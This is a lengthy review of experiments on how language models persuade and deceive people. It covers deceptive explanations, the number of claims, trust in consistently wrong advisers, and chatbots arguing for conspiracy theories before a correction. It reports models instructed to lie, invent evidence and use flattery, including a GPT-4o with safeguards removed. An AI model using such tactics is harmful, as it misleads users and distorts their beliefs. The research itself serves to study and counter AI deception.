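A false statement can persuade people because someone asserts it or because it comes with reasons. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, separated these two effects. They asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines each from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, wrongly about half the time, and participants could revise their ratings. One group saw only the labels, while the other also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. For example, to support a false headline about an event supposedly announced by Planned Parenthood, the explanation described a nationwide bus tour and named a city on the route.

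A false label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. A false explanation added 0.32 points to the rise and 0.72 to the fall. The explanation contributed about 30% of the combined effect in both cases, and the label contributed the rest. These figures probably measure the difference between a false label and an honest one, which would make them larger than the change from what people believed beforehand.

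Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not preregistered this comparison, meaning that they had not committed to it before collecting the data. They suggest that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. Honest explanations may also have had less room to change ratings. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point but down by three.

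Participants found an explanation less credible when its reasons, even if true, would not have supported the verdict. Their scores on a test of reflective thinking did not significantly affect how much the false feedback changed their beliefs. Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments. That would help people detect lies supported by invalid arguments, but not valid arguments based on invented facts.

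An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), reports on 1,192 people because it includes a group who rated trivia statements. The researchers seem to have used the wrong answer for at least one of those statements. They counted "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treated an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The later version's main results cover only the headlines.

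In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested how the style of an AI's answer affects people's beliefs. The 304 American participants rated 24 statements on a slider from 0 to 100, read an AI response to each and rated the statement again. Half the statements were factual claims and half were opinions. The responses gave either little or a lot of detail, such as citations and statistics, in a hedged, neutral or emphatic tone.

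In 21.0% of cases, participants switched to the AI's side. In another 28.7% they became surer of a view that the AI shared, and in 9.0% they held an opposing view less firmly. Their views didn't change in 22.1% of cases and moved away from the AI's position in 19.3%, sometimes because they had misread which side it was on. The AI disagreed with the participant's first answer in only about 43% of cases, and participants switched to its side in roughly half of those.

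The AI was always right about the factual claims, and the opinions had no right answer, so the 21% does not measure how often people accepted falsehoods. But participants did not know that the AI was always right, so the stylistic features that made its true answers convincing would probably help false ones too.

Detailed responses produced more flips. Ratings moved towards the AI by an average of 10.6 points after a hedged response, 15.6 after a neutral one and 13.2 after an emphatic one. Emphatic responses did not cause significantly more flips than hedged ones. People who were unsure at the start changed their ratings the most.

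This fits poorly with Liu and colleagues' explanation for Claude's success. They counted words of extreme certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely", which Claude used more than the human persuaders. In their main analysis, these words accounted for about 1.4 points of Claude's nearly 8-point lead. DeepSeek used them even more often and was less persuasive than Claude. Leaving out expressions of doubt probably makes a false statement more persuasive, but there is little sign that adding emphasis helps further.

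### Many claims, and less accurate ones

Better evidence suggests that persuasiveness depends on the number of factual claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The team compared these ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

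The models received one of eight sets of instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to emphasise facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points, or 27% more. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than the basic instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

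The team used a language model with web search to check 466,769 of these claims. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84). It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. This version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower.

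The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the team told one model to use fabricated information, the model made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The most likely explanation is that models pushed to produce many facts also produce more wrong ones, and that these errors don't make them less persuasive. More claims don't have to mean more errors, though. When the researchers trained models on earlier successful conversations, the models became more accurate and were about as persuasive as before.

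Even if people in the political conversations responded to false claims much as they did to true ones, true arguments had an advantage in the quiz because quiz takers often knew something about the answer, and a false argument had to overcome that. Few people know offhand whether a political claim, such as a statistic about hospital waiting lists, is right. The political conversations also mixed false claims with mostly true ones, in support of a position that was itself neither true nor false.

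A month later, the researchers again questioned people who had talked to GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect on their attitudes to policies remained. The team did not report whether people still believed particular false claims, and someone could forget a made-up statistic but keep the opinion it had helped to form.

### The 2026 experiments with expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, addressed the weakness of the human persuaders in the quiz. Their experiments involved 6,923 people and newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models moved political attitudes 8.2 points further than human persuaders who worked for the same £10 bonus as in the quiz. They also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters could win up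 to £1,000 and had spent about eight paid hours preparing.

When the team limited the models to the debaters' writing speed and message length, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and were only as persuasive as debaters who had received further coaching. Shorter, slower messages differ in other ways too, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims. But the number of claims also predicted persuasion well across the 13 groups of persuaders in the first two experiments, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Words of extreme certainty could not explain the models' advantage, because the models used fewer of them than the humans did.

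Listeners were poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Listeners also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

These experiments support the finding that models persuade better than paid humans, but they don't replicate the deceptive half of the quiz, because the models argued for policies and weren't told to defend false answers.

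In September 2026, the team questioned 2,782 participants again, most of them about ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### From paid experiments to everyday use

All these results come from paid participants. Quiz takers had to spend at least two minutes on each question and could not look anything up, while someone using a chatbot at home can close the window or check another source. In both sets of political experiments, participants could stop after two exchanges, but most continued well beyond that. Even so, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) caution that people may not choose to have long, demanding political conversations outside a survey.

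The researchers also chose topics on which people could be persuaded. Few people care much about the capital of Vanuatu, and for one of the 2025 experiments the team picked political positions with moderate support. Beliefs that matter more to people are probably harder to change, since Wu and colleagues' participants shifted less when they were sure of their first answer. But someone who asks a chatbot about a new symptom or an unfamiliar tax rule may be more like the quiz takers, with no firm belief to begin with.

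Some evidence suggests that the persuasion affects behaviour. In one of the 2026 experiments, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The stakes were tiny, and the model was arguing for a real charity.

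The biggest difference from ordinary use is that the researchers told the models to persuade and, in the quiz, to lie. An assistant that makes a mistake usually has no instruction to defend it. In that respect, the experiments probably overestimate how persuasive everyday errors are. They are better evidence of what someone could do by deploying a model to mislead people.

These experiments may understate the problem in another respect. The quiz takers' partner argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so its choice of answer was not evidence by itself. The quiz takers also knew that it might be unhelpful. A user whose assistant is right 80% of the time has good reason to believe it, and its errors are as fluent and detailed as its correct answers. Danry and colleagues' experiment is closest to this situation, since people often ask a chatbot whether something they have read is true,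 but its AI was also wrong half the time. A better test would let a current assistant make its own mistakes, at its usual rate, on questions that the users had chosen.

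## An assistant that is wrong every time

Liu and colleagues told their quiz takers the right answers only after the quiz, so nobody learned partway through that a partner had misled them. The partner was also wrong only about half the time. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) changed both conditions in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In their experiments, some people talked to an assistant that argued for the wrong answer in four consecutive conversations. Some of them saw the right answer after each conversation ("ground-truth feedback"), and others never did.

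### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants began by answering 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers. One question was which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward. The correct answer is forward. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. The team had picked questions that people find hard, and in the first experiment participants got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

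The software then chose five questions for each participant to discuss, including the two they had most confidently got right and the two they had most confidently got wrong. Participants exchanged messages about each question with "an advisor" for up to five minutes and then answered it again. The team warned them in the instructions that the advisor might not always be correct. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and has since withdrawn. The team told it which answer to argue for, allowed it to lie and forbade it to change sides.

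The assistant was right in all four of these conversations, in two of them or in none, depending on the group. In the fifth conversation, which measured how much people relied on the assistant, it always argued against the participant's first answer. In the first two experiments, this made it right for about half of the participants in each group, including the group whose assistant had been wrong all four times.

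### How the team measured persuasion

The simpler of the two measures is the share of people who chose the assistant's answer after the conversation. The other is the change in each person's confidence, on a scale from −100 (certain of their own first answer) to +100 (certain of the assistant's). The team halved this change to make it comparable with other studies. For example, someone who began 20% confident in their own answer and ended 76% confident in the assistant's moved from −20 to +76, a change of 96 points, or 48 after halving.

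Some people would change their answers without any persuasion, so Jones and colleagues compared the first measure with a chance baseline of (1 − c)/2, where c is a person's starting confidence from 0 to 1. Someone who is 20% confident has a (1 − 0.2)/2 = 40% chance of switching. The chance is zero for someone who is certain and 50% for someone who is completely unsure. The baseline averaged 40% in the first experiment, where people were unsure about the final question, but only about 2.8% in the third, because there they were sure about it.

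The baseline is an assumption about how people behave, since no group simply answered the questions a second time. It also depends on 0% confidence meaning a coin toss. A participant who used 50% to mean a coin toss would get a baseline of 25% instead of 50%. This hardly matters when an assistant persuades 95% of people, but it matters more when the comparison is between 61% and 40%.

The table gives the share of people who took the adviser's side on the final question.

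| Experiment | Adviser | Right answers shown | Right all four times | Right twice | Wrong all four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | Bare hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | Bare hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
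| 4 | Human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

### Questions people were unsure about

In the first experiment, all 123 participants saw the right answer after each conversation. They adjusted only partly to the assistant's record. The assistant that had been wrong four times still persuaded 61% of people, significantly more than the baseline. The difference between the best and worst records was significant on both measures, but the difference between being right twice and never being right was not. Averaged over all three groups, confidence on the final question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

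The second experiment, with 128 people, repeated the first without feedback. The assistant's record made no difference, and an assistant that had been wrong four times persuaded 89% of people.

A sensible person might do the same. Suppose she is 20% confident in her answer, which on the team's scale means she thinks it is 60% likely to be right, and she expects assistants to be right 80% of the time. When the assistant disagrees with her, it is 73% likely to be right by Bayes' rule, so she should switch to its answer. If nobody tells her about its errors, she has little reason to change her estimate of its accuracy.

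Feedback changes this calculation less than one might expect. If her 80% rests on the equivalent of ten past answers, eight of them right, then four errors lower the assistant's record to eight out of fourteen, or 57%. The chance that it is right about the final question falls to 47%, so 61% is somewhat too high for a person like her. Someone who concluded that the assistant was wrong by design should have done the opposite of what it advised, but few people seem to have concluded this.

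The design also removed a clue people would often have outside the laboratory. Each person discussed two right and two wrong answers of her own, so an assistant that was always right and one that was always wrong each agreed with her twice and disagreed twice. Without feedback, she could tell which one she had only by the quality of its arguments. In ordinary use, an assistant that was always wrong would keep contradicting things its user knew. The second experiment therefore probably exaggerates how long such an assistant would go undetected, at least on subjects the user knows something about.

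### Questions people were sure about

The first two experiments took place at different times, so their participants might have differed in ways other than the feedback they received. In the third, the team randomly assigned feedback among 420 people. They also made it harder for the assistant to persuade people on the final question. Each person discussed the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

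With feedback, the assistant that had been right talked 67% of people out of a correct answer, and the one that had been wrong talked 21% out of one. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly. These errors are worse than those in the second experiment. A person who is 95% confident and expects assistants to be right 80% of the time should give the assistant only about a 9% chance of being right when it disagrees with her. But confidence was a poor guide on these questions. Across the four experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, and a person who knew she was wrong that often when confident would have good reason to listen to the assistant.

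Jones and colleagues report that the 21% was not significantly above the 2.8% baseline (p = 0.067), but the group had only about 50 people, so this doesn't show that the assistant had lost its influence. It probably still persuaded some people who had just seen it fail four times.

Half of the participants in this experiment had no conversation and instead saw one message that named A or B as the correct answer, without giving reasons. These hints persuaded 17% of people on the final question, compared with 42% for conversations. Reasons seem to have mattered more here than in Danry and colleagues' experiment with headlines, where a label without reasons produced most of the effect. The instructions may also explain part of the gap between hints and conversations, because they described the hint as coming from "an experimental AI assistant" but called the conversation partner only an adviser.

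Feedback also mattered for hints, and the effect of a good record on whether people switched was not significantly larger in conversation than with hints. People may have learned how often the assistant was right, as they would with any signal, without forming anything like a relationship with it. The effect on the secondary measure, change in confidence, was larger in conversation, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049).

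### Human advisers

For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited Americans online. Some participants were advised by GPT-5, a model from August 2025, and others by another participant. Everyone who made decisions saw the right answers, and the adviser had been right either two or four times before the final question.

Across all five conversations, people ended up with the answer their adviser argued for 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% of the time when it was a human. Both figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start. When the adviser disagreed in the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of people and humans persuaded 50%.

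The human advisers were weaker opponents than the persuaders in Liu and colleagues' quiz, who competed for a bonus. The advisers received a flat $11 and argued against their own first answer almost half the time. Their messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Some gave bad reasons for right answers, such as that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". When they argued for the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

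A good record helped GPT-5 much more than it helped humans. GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people on the final question after being right four times and 55% after being right twice. Humans with the same records persuaded 51% and 45%, which was not a significant difference. Participants noticed that the consistently right humans had made few errors, but rated their reliability at 4.3 out of 7, against 5.4 for GPT-5 with the same record. This may be because people who hear a muddled argument for a correct answer put the success down to luck.

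### Whether people learn to trust an assistant

The team concluded that people start with high trust in language models and lose it when they see errors. They had expected people to be wary of an assistant at first and to rely on it more as it proved itself. In the second experiment, when people got no feedback, the assistant was about as persuasive as the one that was always right had been in the first. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation, whichever group they were in. In the last conversation, it persuaded 90% of the group for which it had always been right, which was not a significant increase.

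The first half of that conclusion is well supported. The second half, that people don't gain trust, is less certain because the assistant often had little room to become more persuasive. When it had room, a good record made it more persuasive. In the third experiment, the consistently right assistant persuaded 38% of people who received no feedback and 67% of those who did. That 29-point gain is about as large as the consistently wrong assistant's 27-point loss. From the feedback, people also learned that two of their four confident answers had been wrong, which may have made them more willing to accept any advice. But this would have helped the consistently wrong assistant too, and its influence fell.

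The fourth experiment also supports this conclusion. In an exploratory comparison, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5's 74% success rate in the first conversation, in the group where it was right half the time, with its 90% success rate after a perfect record. The increase was significant (p = 0.041), but only marginally so in a second version of the analysis. The best interpretation is that people start out trusting a language model a good deal, and that confirmed successes can increase this trust, much as confirmed errors reduce it. Without confirmation, trust did not reliably rise or fall.

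One result suggests that people can notice falsehoods without trusting their source any less. In the first conversation of the second experiment, the assistant persuaded 88% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 54% when it did not. Afterwards, participants rated the consistently right assistant as having been wrong less often than the other two. Yet those who had heard four false arguments were just as likely to follow the assistant at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. This is reasonable if a person knows that she may be the one who is wrong, but it means that winning an argument with a chatbot may not make her more careful the next time.

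### When the truth had an advantage

Liu and colleagues' quiz suggested a truth advantage, but Jones and colleagues found none on the final questions of their first two experiments. In the first experiment, the assistant was slightly more successful with false answers (82%) than with true ones (76%), though the difference was not significant.

To find out when true answers might be more persuasive than false ones, they pooled 677 conversations from the four experiments in which a language model disagreed with the participant and its record did not reveal whether it was telling the truth. The model persuaded participants 81% of the time when its answer was true and 71% when it was false. This gap grew with participants' confidence, from about one percentage point among those who were 50% confident to about 17 among those who were 90% confident. Almost all of that increase came from people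 who had been right. Confidence made them harder to mislead, but people who were confidently wrong were nearly as easy to correct as people who were unsure.

True answers had an advantage only in conversation. In the third experiment, bare hints persuaded people of false answers slightly more often than of true ones. People with some knowledge can presumably expose a bad argument by discussing it, but a hint gives them no argument to examine. The advantage was clearest with human advisers, who succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for true answers and 33% when arguing for false ones on the final question. They did worst when arguing for false answers they had rejected themselves.

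Language models may argue more persuasively for true answers because those are usually their default answers, not because they are true. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would normally have answered these questions correctly, so when the team told them to argue for a falsehood, they also had to argue against their own default. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models persuade better when they defend positions they already hold. If that explains the advantage, it would disappear when a model's default answer is wrong, which is usually the case when a chatbot misinforms someone.

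Confidence had a different effect in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026). In each of 160 rounds, 377 Americans judged from a photograph whether someone was over 21, then saw an AI recommendation. Their beliefs moved furthest when they had been nearly certain and the recommendation contradicted them. The two findings are compatible, since a person who goes from 95% certain to 60% has moved a long way but has not changed sides. People also have fewer grounds for disputing a recommendation about a photograph than one about a physics question.

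### Mistakes and deception

After the conversations, participants rated two explanations for the assistant's errors on scales from 1 to 7: that it had made mistakes or had wrong information, and that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. In the first experiment, people who had met the consistently wrong assistant rated these explanations 5.7 and 5.9 on average. Those who had met the assistant that was right half the time rated both 4.9. The falsehoods were deliberate, since the researchers had assigned them. Jones and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling ignorance from malice.

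However, people did not have to choose between the two explanations, and an average of 4.9 on both could include some who were sure of a mistake and others who were sure of deception. For the consistently wrong assistant, the averages are so high that many people must have thought both explanations likely. The consent form had mentioned deception, which gave them some reason to suspect it. Users of an ordinary chatbot get no such notice and may be quicker to assume an honest mistake.

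Jones and colleagues used another language model to label all 3,563 conversations. When the AI advisers argued for a false answer, they made false statements 94% of the time. Only 1.4% of conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones, a tactic called paltering. However, the human coders who checked the labels often disagreed about what counted as misleading.

Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. This held even for flattery in the assistant's first message, after the team controlled for how the participant had opened the conversation. The team did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success. People who dislike effortful thinking were somewhat easier to persuade in the first three experiments, but people who said they had studied the subject were no better at resisting.

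### Students, stakes and models

All the participants in the first three experiments were psychology students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. The online sample in the fourth had an average age of 37 and also adjusted to the adviser's record, so that finding does not depend on students. The fourth experiment had no group without feedback, so the more worrying finding, that people don't adjust without feedback, comes only from students who talked to GPT-4.5.

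Participants earned nothing extra for being right, so they may have put little effort into questions about balloons and canoes. Two other projects suggest that money helps but doesn't solve the problem. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people difficult questions and offered some of them AI advice that was deliberately wrong. Those with access to the advice were right about a third as often as those without, and nearly twice as confident. When the team rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, people asked for the advice less, followed it less and answered more accurately.

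Marcoccia and colleagues also let people answer "I don't know", which Jones and colleagues did not. Access to AI almost eliminated that response. Rewards and penalties made it somewhat more common, but people with AI still gave it far less often than people without. This effect can't be detected when people have to choose between two answers.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three studies in which 1,372 participants solved reasoning problems and could consult a chatbot that was secretly accurate on some problems and faulty on others. In the first study, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong, compared with people who had no chatbot. The third study combined payment with feedback on each problem, and the faulty answers still lowered accuracy. Feedback is probably less useful against a chatbot like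 this than against one that is always wrong, because people who learn that it erred on one problem still don't know whether it will err on the next.

Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments had only five short conversations with the assistant, all in one sitting. People who have used an assistant for months will have seen it succeed many times, so four errors might change their minds less. They also usually don't find out so quickly that an answer was wrong. They ask about things they don't know, and if they take bad dietary or career advice, they may find out years later or never.

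### Feedback as a correction

Ground-truth feedback is a nearly ideal correction from an outside source. It arrived as soon as the participant had given her second answer, it stated what was true, and she had no reason to doubt it. It reduced reliance by almost 30 percentage points both times the team measured its effect. After four such corrections, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded 61% of unsure people instead of 89%, and 21% of confident people instead of 48%.

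Those drops were in trust in the agent. The team never asked the same questions again after giving feedback, so the experiments don't show how feedback affected belief in the corrected claims. A participant may have read that the balloon moves forwards and still thought that it moves backwards. The results can't show whether there was a continued influence effect or how large it was.

The results also can't show what would happen if the assistant withdrew its own errors. Feedback reveals that an assistant was wrong, while a retraction also shows that the assistant can notice a mistake and is willing to admit it. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, a chatbot's self-correction changed beliefs as much as an outside correction did, and the chatbot kept more of its credibility. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's apology restored 44%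 of the trust lost after one failure and 38% after another. Four retractions in a row might still be as damaging as four outside corrections, or more damaging, if people began to wonder why the assistant kept getting things wrong.

GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned its position, against its instructions. Across the four experiments, language models gave way in 4% of conversations. When participants had disagreed from the start, the models persuaded them 71% of the time if they held firm and 8% if they gave way. Retraction may not explain all of that gap, because the models gave way more often to people who were already resisting and on falsehoods that were hard to defend. Nearly half the cases involved a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. GPT-4.5 had to argue that the jar was half full on day 5, when the answer is day 9, and it gave way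 more than half the time. Many of those participants would have kept the right answer anyway. GPT-5 never gave way in 702 conversations, partly because the team had dropped the sourdough question by then.

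## Chatbots that argue for conspiracy theories and are then corrected

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people still believed a falsehood after it was corrected, which Jones and colleagues had not measured. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, a language model argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Participants who had heard the case for the theory then learned that the model had misled them, and they talked to a second chatbot that rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first two experiments, arguing for the theory raised belief about as much as arguing against it lowered belief, and the correction brought the raised belief down to slightly below its starting level.

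### Undecided participants

Each participant described a conspiracy theory that they were unsure about and gave reasons for believing and for doubting it. A language model screened the answers, and people who sounded firmly convinced either way had one chance to try again. The software then condensed the theory into a single statement, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers analysed only people whose first rating was between 25 and 75.

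Costello's team randomly assigned people who were undecided about a conspiracy theory to hear the model argue for it or against it. If the team had instead tried to talk sceptics into a theory and believers out of one, a difference between the two results might have come from the many other ways sceptics and believers differ, rather than from the side the model took. The average starting belief in Study 1 was 55, which left nearly as much room for belief to rise as to fall.

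Popular topics included the assassination of John F. Kennedy, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and election fraud. An AI fact-checker with access to the web rated 91% of the chosen theories as false and 2% as true, so a chatbot arguing for a theory was almost always arguing for something false.

Participants knew they were talking to an AI assistant. They could send it up to ten messages and could stop after two. Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards left after further training, and Study 2 used the standard version. In both studies, the instructions allowed the model to lie and invent evidence.

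### Belief rose as easily as it fell

The table gives the average change in belief right after the first conversation. It also shows how many of the model's substantive claims were clearly false, meaning the fact-checker scored them below 40 out of 100 for accuracy. The model made 12 or 13 such claims in an average conversation.

| Study | Model | People | Argued for the theory | Argued against it | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
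|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o without safeguards | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In Studies 1 and 2, the rise and the fall in belief did not differ significantly in size. The confidence intervals are consistent with a truth advantage of at most about one point in Study 1 and about 3.6 points in Study 2.

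This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that true answers had almost no advantage among people who were unsure. Costello's team chose people without firm views, who probably knew little they could use against a false argument. The results therefore don't rule out that true arguments have an advantage among people who know the subject better.

The researchers also express the rise in Study 1 as 1.19 standard deviations, which would be a huge effect in most psychological research. But the change in points is easier to interpret, because they kept only people who started between 25 and 75, so the starting ratings varied less than they would in the general public.

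The averages don't show that large changes were more common when the model argued against the theory. In Study 1, 16% of those who heard the case against the theory moved at least 40 points in the model's direction, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The model persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, and a smaller number to give one up almost entirely. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large or lasting changes. But part of the difference could come from the scale, because nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points and nobody who started below 40 could fall by that much. The average starting belief was 55, so more people probably started above 60 than below 40.

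The standard model promoted conspiracy theories as often as the altered one. In both studies, another AI system judged that the model's first substantive reply tried to persuade the participant in 97% of the conversations in which it had to argue for a theory. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-4o evidently didn't cover this request.

### One participant and the chemtrails theory

Costello and colleagues illustrate the design with a participant in Study 2 who was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Believers call the white lines behind aircraft "chemtrails". The participant first rated the theory at 49. GPT-4o then endorsed the theory and supported it with invented evidence. The participant began by voicing a tentative concern but was soon calling on people to stand up to those in power, and then rated the theory at 99. In the correction, the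 second chatbot explained that the lines are contrails, and the participant's final rating was 10.

This person's belief rose by 50 points and then fell by 89. On average, belief in the study rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4, so this case was not typical.

### A disclosure and a second conversation

For the correction, participants first read that the AI might have given them false or misleading information and that the study was about persuasion by AI. They had to answer questions to confirm that they had understood. Then they talked to another copy of the model, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and instructions to identify each false claim and rebut it in detail. Participants could again send up to ten messages. Afterwards they rated the theory a third time.

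In Study 1, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points from its peak, leaving it 5.8 points below its starting level. In Study 2, belief fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below its starting level. Both final ratings were significantly lower than the starting ones.

Few corrections outside a laboratory are this thorough. The chatbot could respond to exactly what each participant had heard and said, whereas a newspaper correcting an article doesn't know which parts a given reader believed. The correction also came from the researchers, who had just admitted to the deception and had no obvious reason to lie. Some participants may have lowered their ratings because they could tell which answer was now expected.

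*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) helps to show which parts of such a conversation matter. An AI tried to change the minds of 2,193 Americans who already believed a conspiracy theory, with an average belief rating of about 81. In the first of two experiments, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. Other versions each changed one feature. Belief fell by 11.6 points when the AI only had to inform people, by 11.9 when the instructions presented the exchange as a debate, and by 13.8 when the AI's replies were about half as long. It fell by only 3.8 points when the AI had to persuade people without facts or reasoned arguments.

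Each of these comparisons could reliably detect only a difference of at least six or seven points or so, so tone or length may still have smaller effects. In the second experiment, a single message written for the participant lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a conversation. If the same holds for people whom a chatbot has just misled, most of the correction's benefit came from its evidence, and a single well-informed message might have worked nearly as well. This would also suggest that a chatbot that withdrew its claims without giving contrary evidence would have achieved much less.

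### Three tests of the correction

| Test | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Against the peak | 19.2 points lower | 15.4 points lower |
| Against baseline belief | 5.8 points lower | 3.2 points lower |
| Against people who heard only the case against the theory | about 6 points higher | about 10 points higher |

After the correction, belief in the theory fell well below its peak. It also fell below baseline, which Costello and colleagues describe as more than undoing the effect. But the second chatbot also gave evidence against the theory, so a final rating below baseline doesn't prove that the falsehoods had no lasting effect.

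In Study 1, average belief rose from about 55 to 69 and then fell to 49. Most of the theories were false, but after two conversations and a written admission that the AI had misled them, people were still about as unsure as they had been at the start.

The third test requires a group that received the correction without hearing the falsehoods, and neither study had one. The last row of the table uses the closest substitute, people to whom the model argued against the theory from the start. In Study 1, they ended about 12 points below their baseline, while people the model had first misled ended about 6 points below theirs. The two groups were about 26 points apart immediately after the first conversation, so the correction closed roughly three-quarters of the gap. In Study 2, it narrowed the gap from 25 points to 10, or by about three-fifths.

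The remaining distance may not be a continued influence effect, because the two groups had different kinds of conversation. The model that argued against a theory could use any points likely to persuade the participant. The correcting model had to address what the participant had already been told, and a list of rebuttals may persuade people less than a case built around their own reasons for belief.

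The misled participants had also heard true statements that seemed to support the theory. In Study 1, nearly three-quarters of the model's claims for a theory were not clearly false, and rebutting the false ones did not refute the others. Someone who learns a real fact that slightly supports a theory has some reason to end up believing it more than someone who never heard that fact.

The disclosure could have affected the ratings in either direction. People who had just learned that an AI had lied to them may have been reluctant to believe the next one, which would make the correction look less persuasive than its evidence would otherwise have been. Or they may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, in which case the real difference between the groups was larger than the ratings suggest. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told some people beforehand that the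 AI would try to change their minds, and this did not detectably reduce its effect, but learning that an AI has lied is a stronger reason for distrust.

In Study 4, which used newer models, both groups received the correction. Costello and colleagues report that it reversed the effect of the misleading conversations and preserved the effect of the debunking ones. This makes it less likely that any second conversation about the AI's errors simply pushes people back towards their original opinion, because then belief should have risen again among people who had heard the case against the theory.

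Study 4 still lacks a group that received only the correction. Before the correction, one group had heard an argument against the theory and the other an argument for it. Even if the correction had completely undone the falsehoods' effect, the first group might well believe the theory less, because its members had heard two conversations that undermined the theory and the second group had heard only one.

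A better design would randomly assign a third group to chat about something unrelated before the correction. Each person in this group could receive the rebuttals that the second chatbot wrote for someone else with the same theory, edited to remove references to what the first chatbot said. Any difference between the final beliefs of this group and the misled group would then come from the first conversation.

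### Early and late debunking

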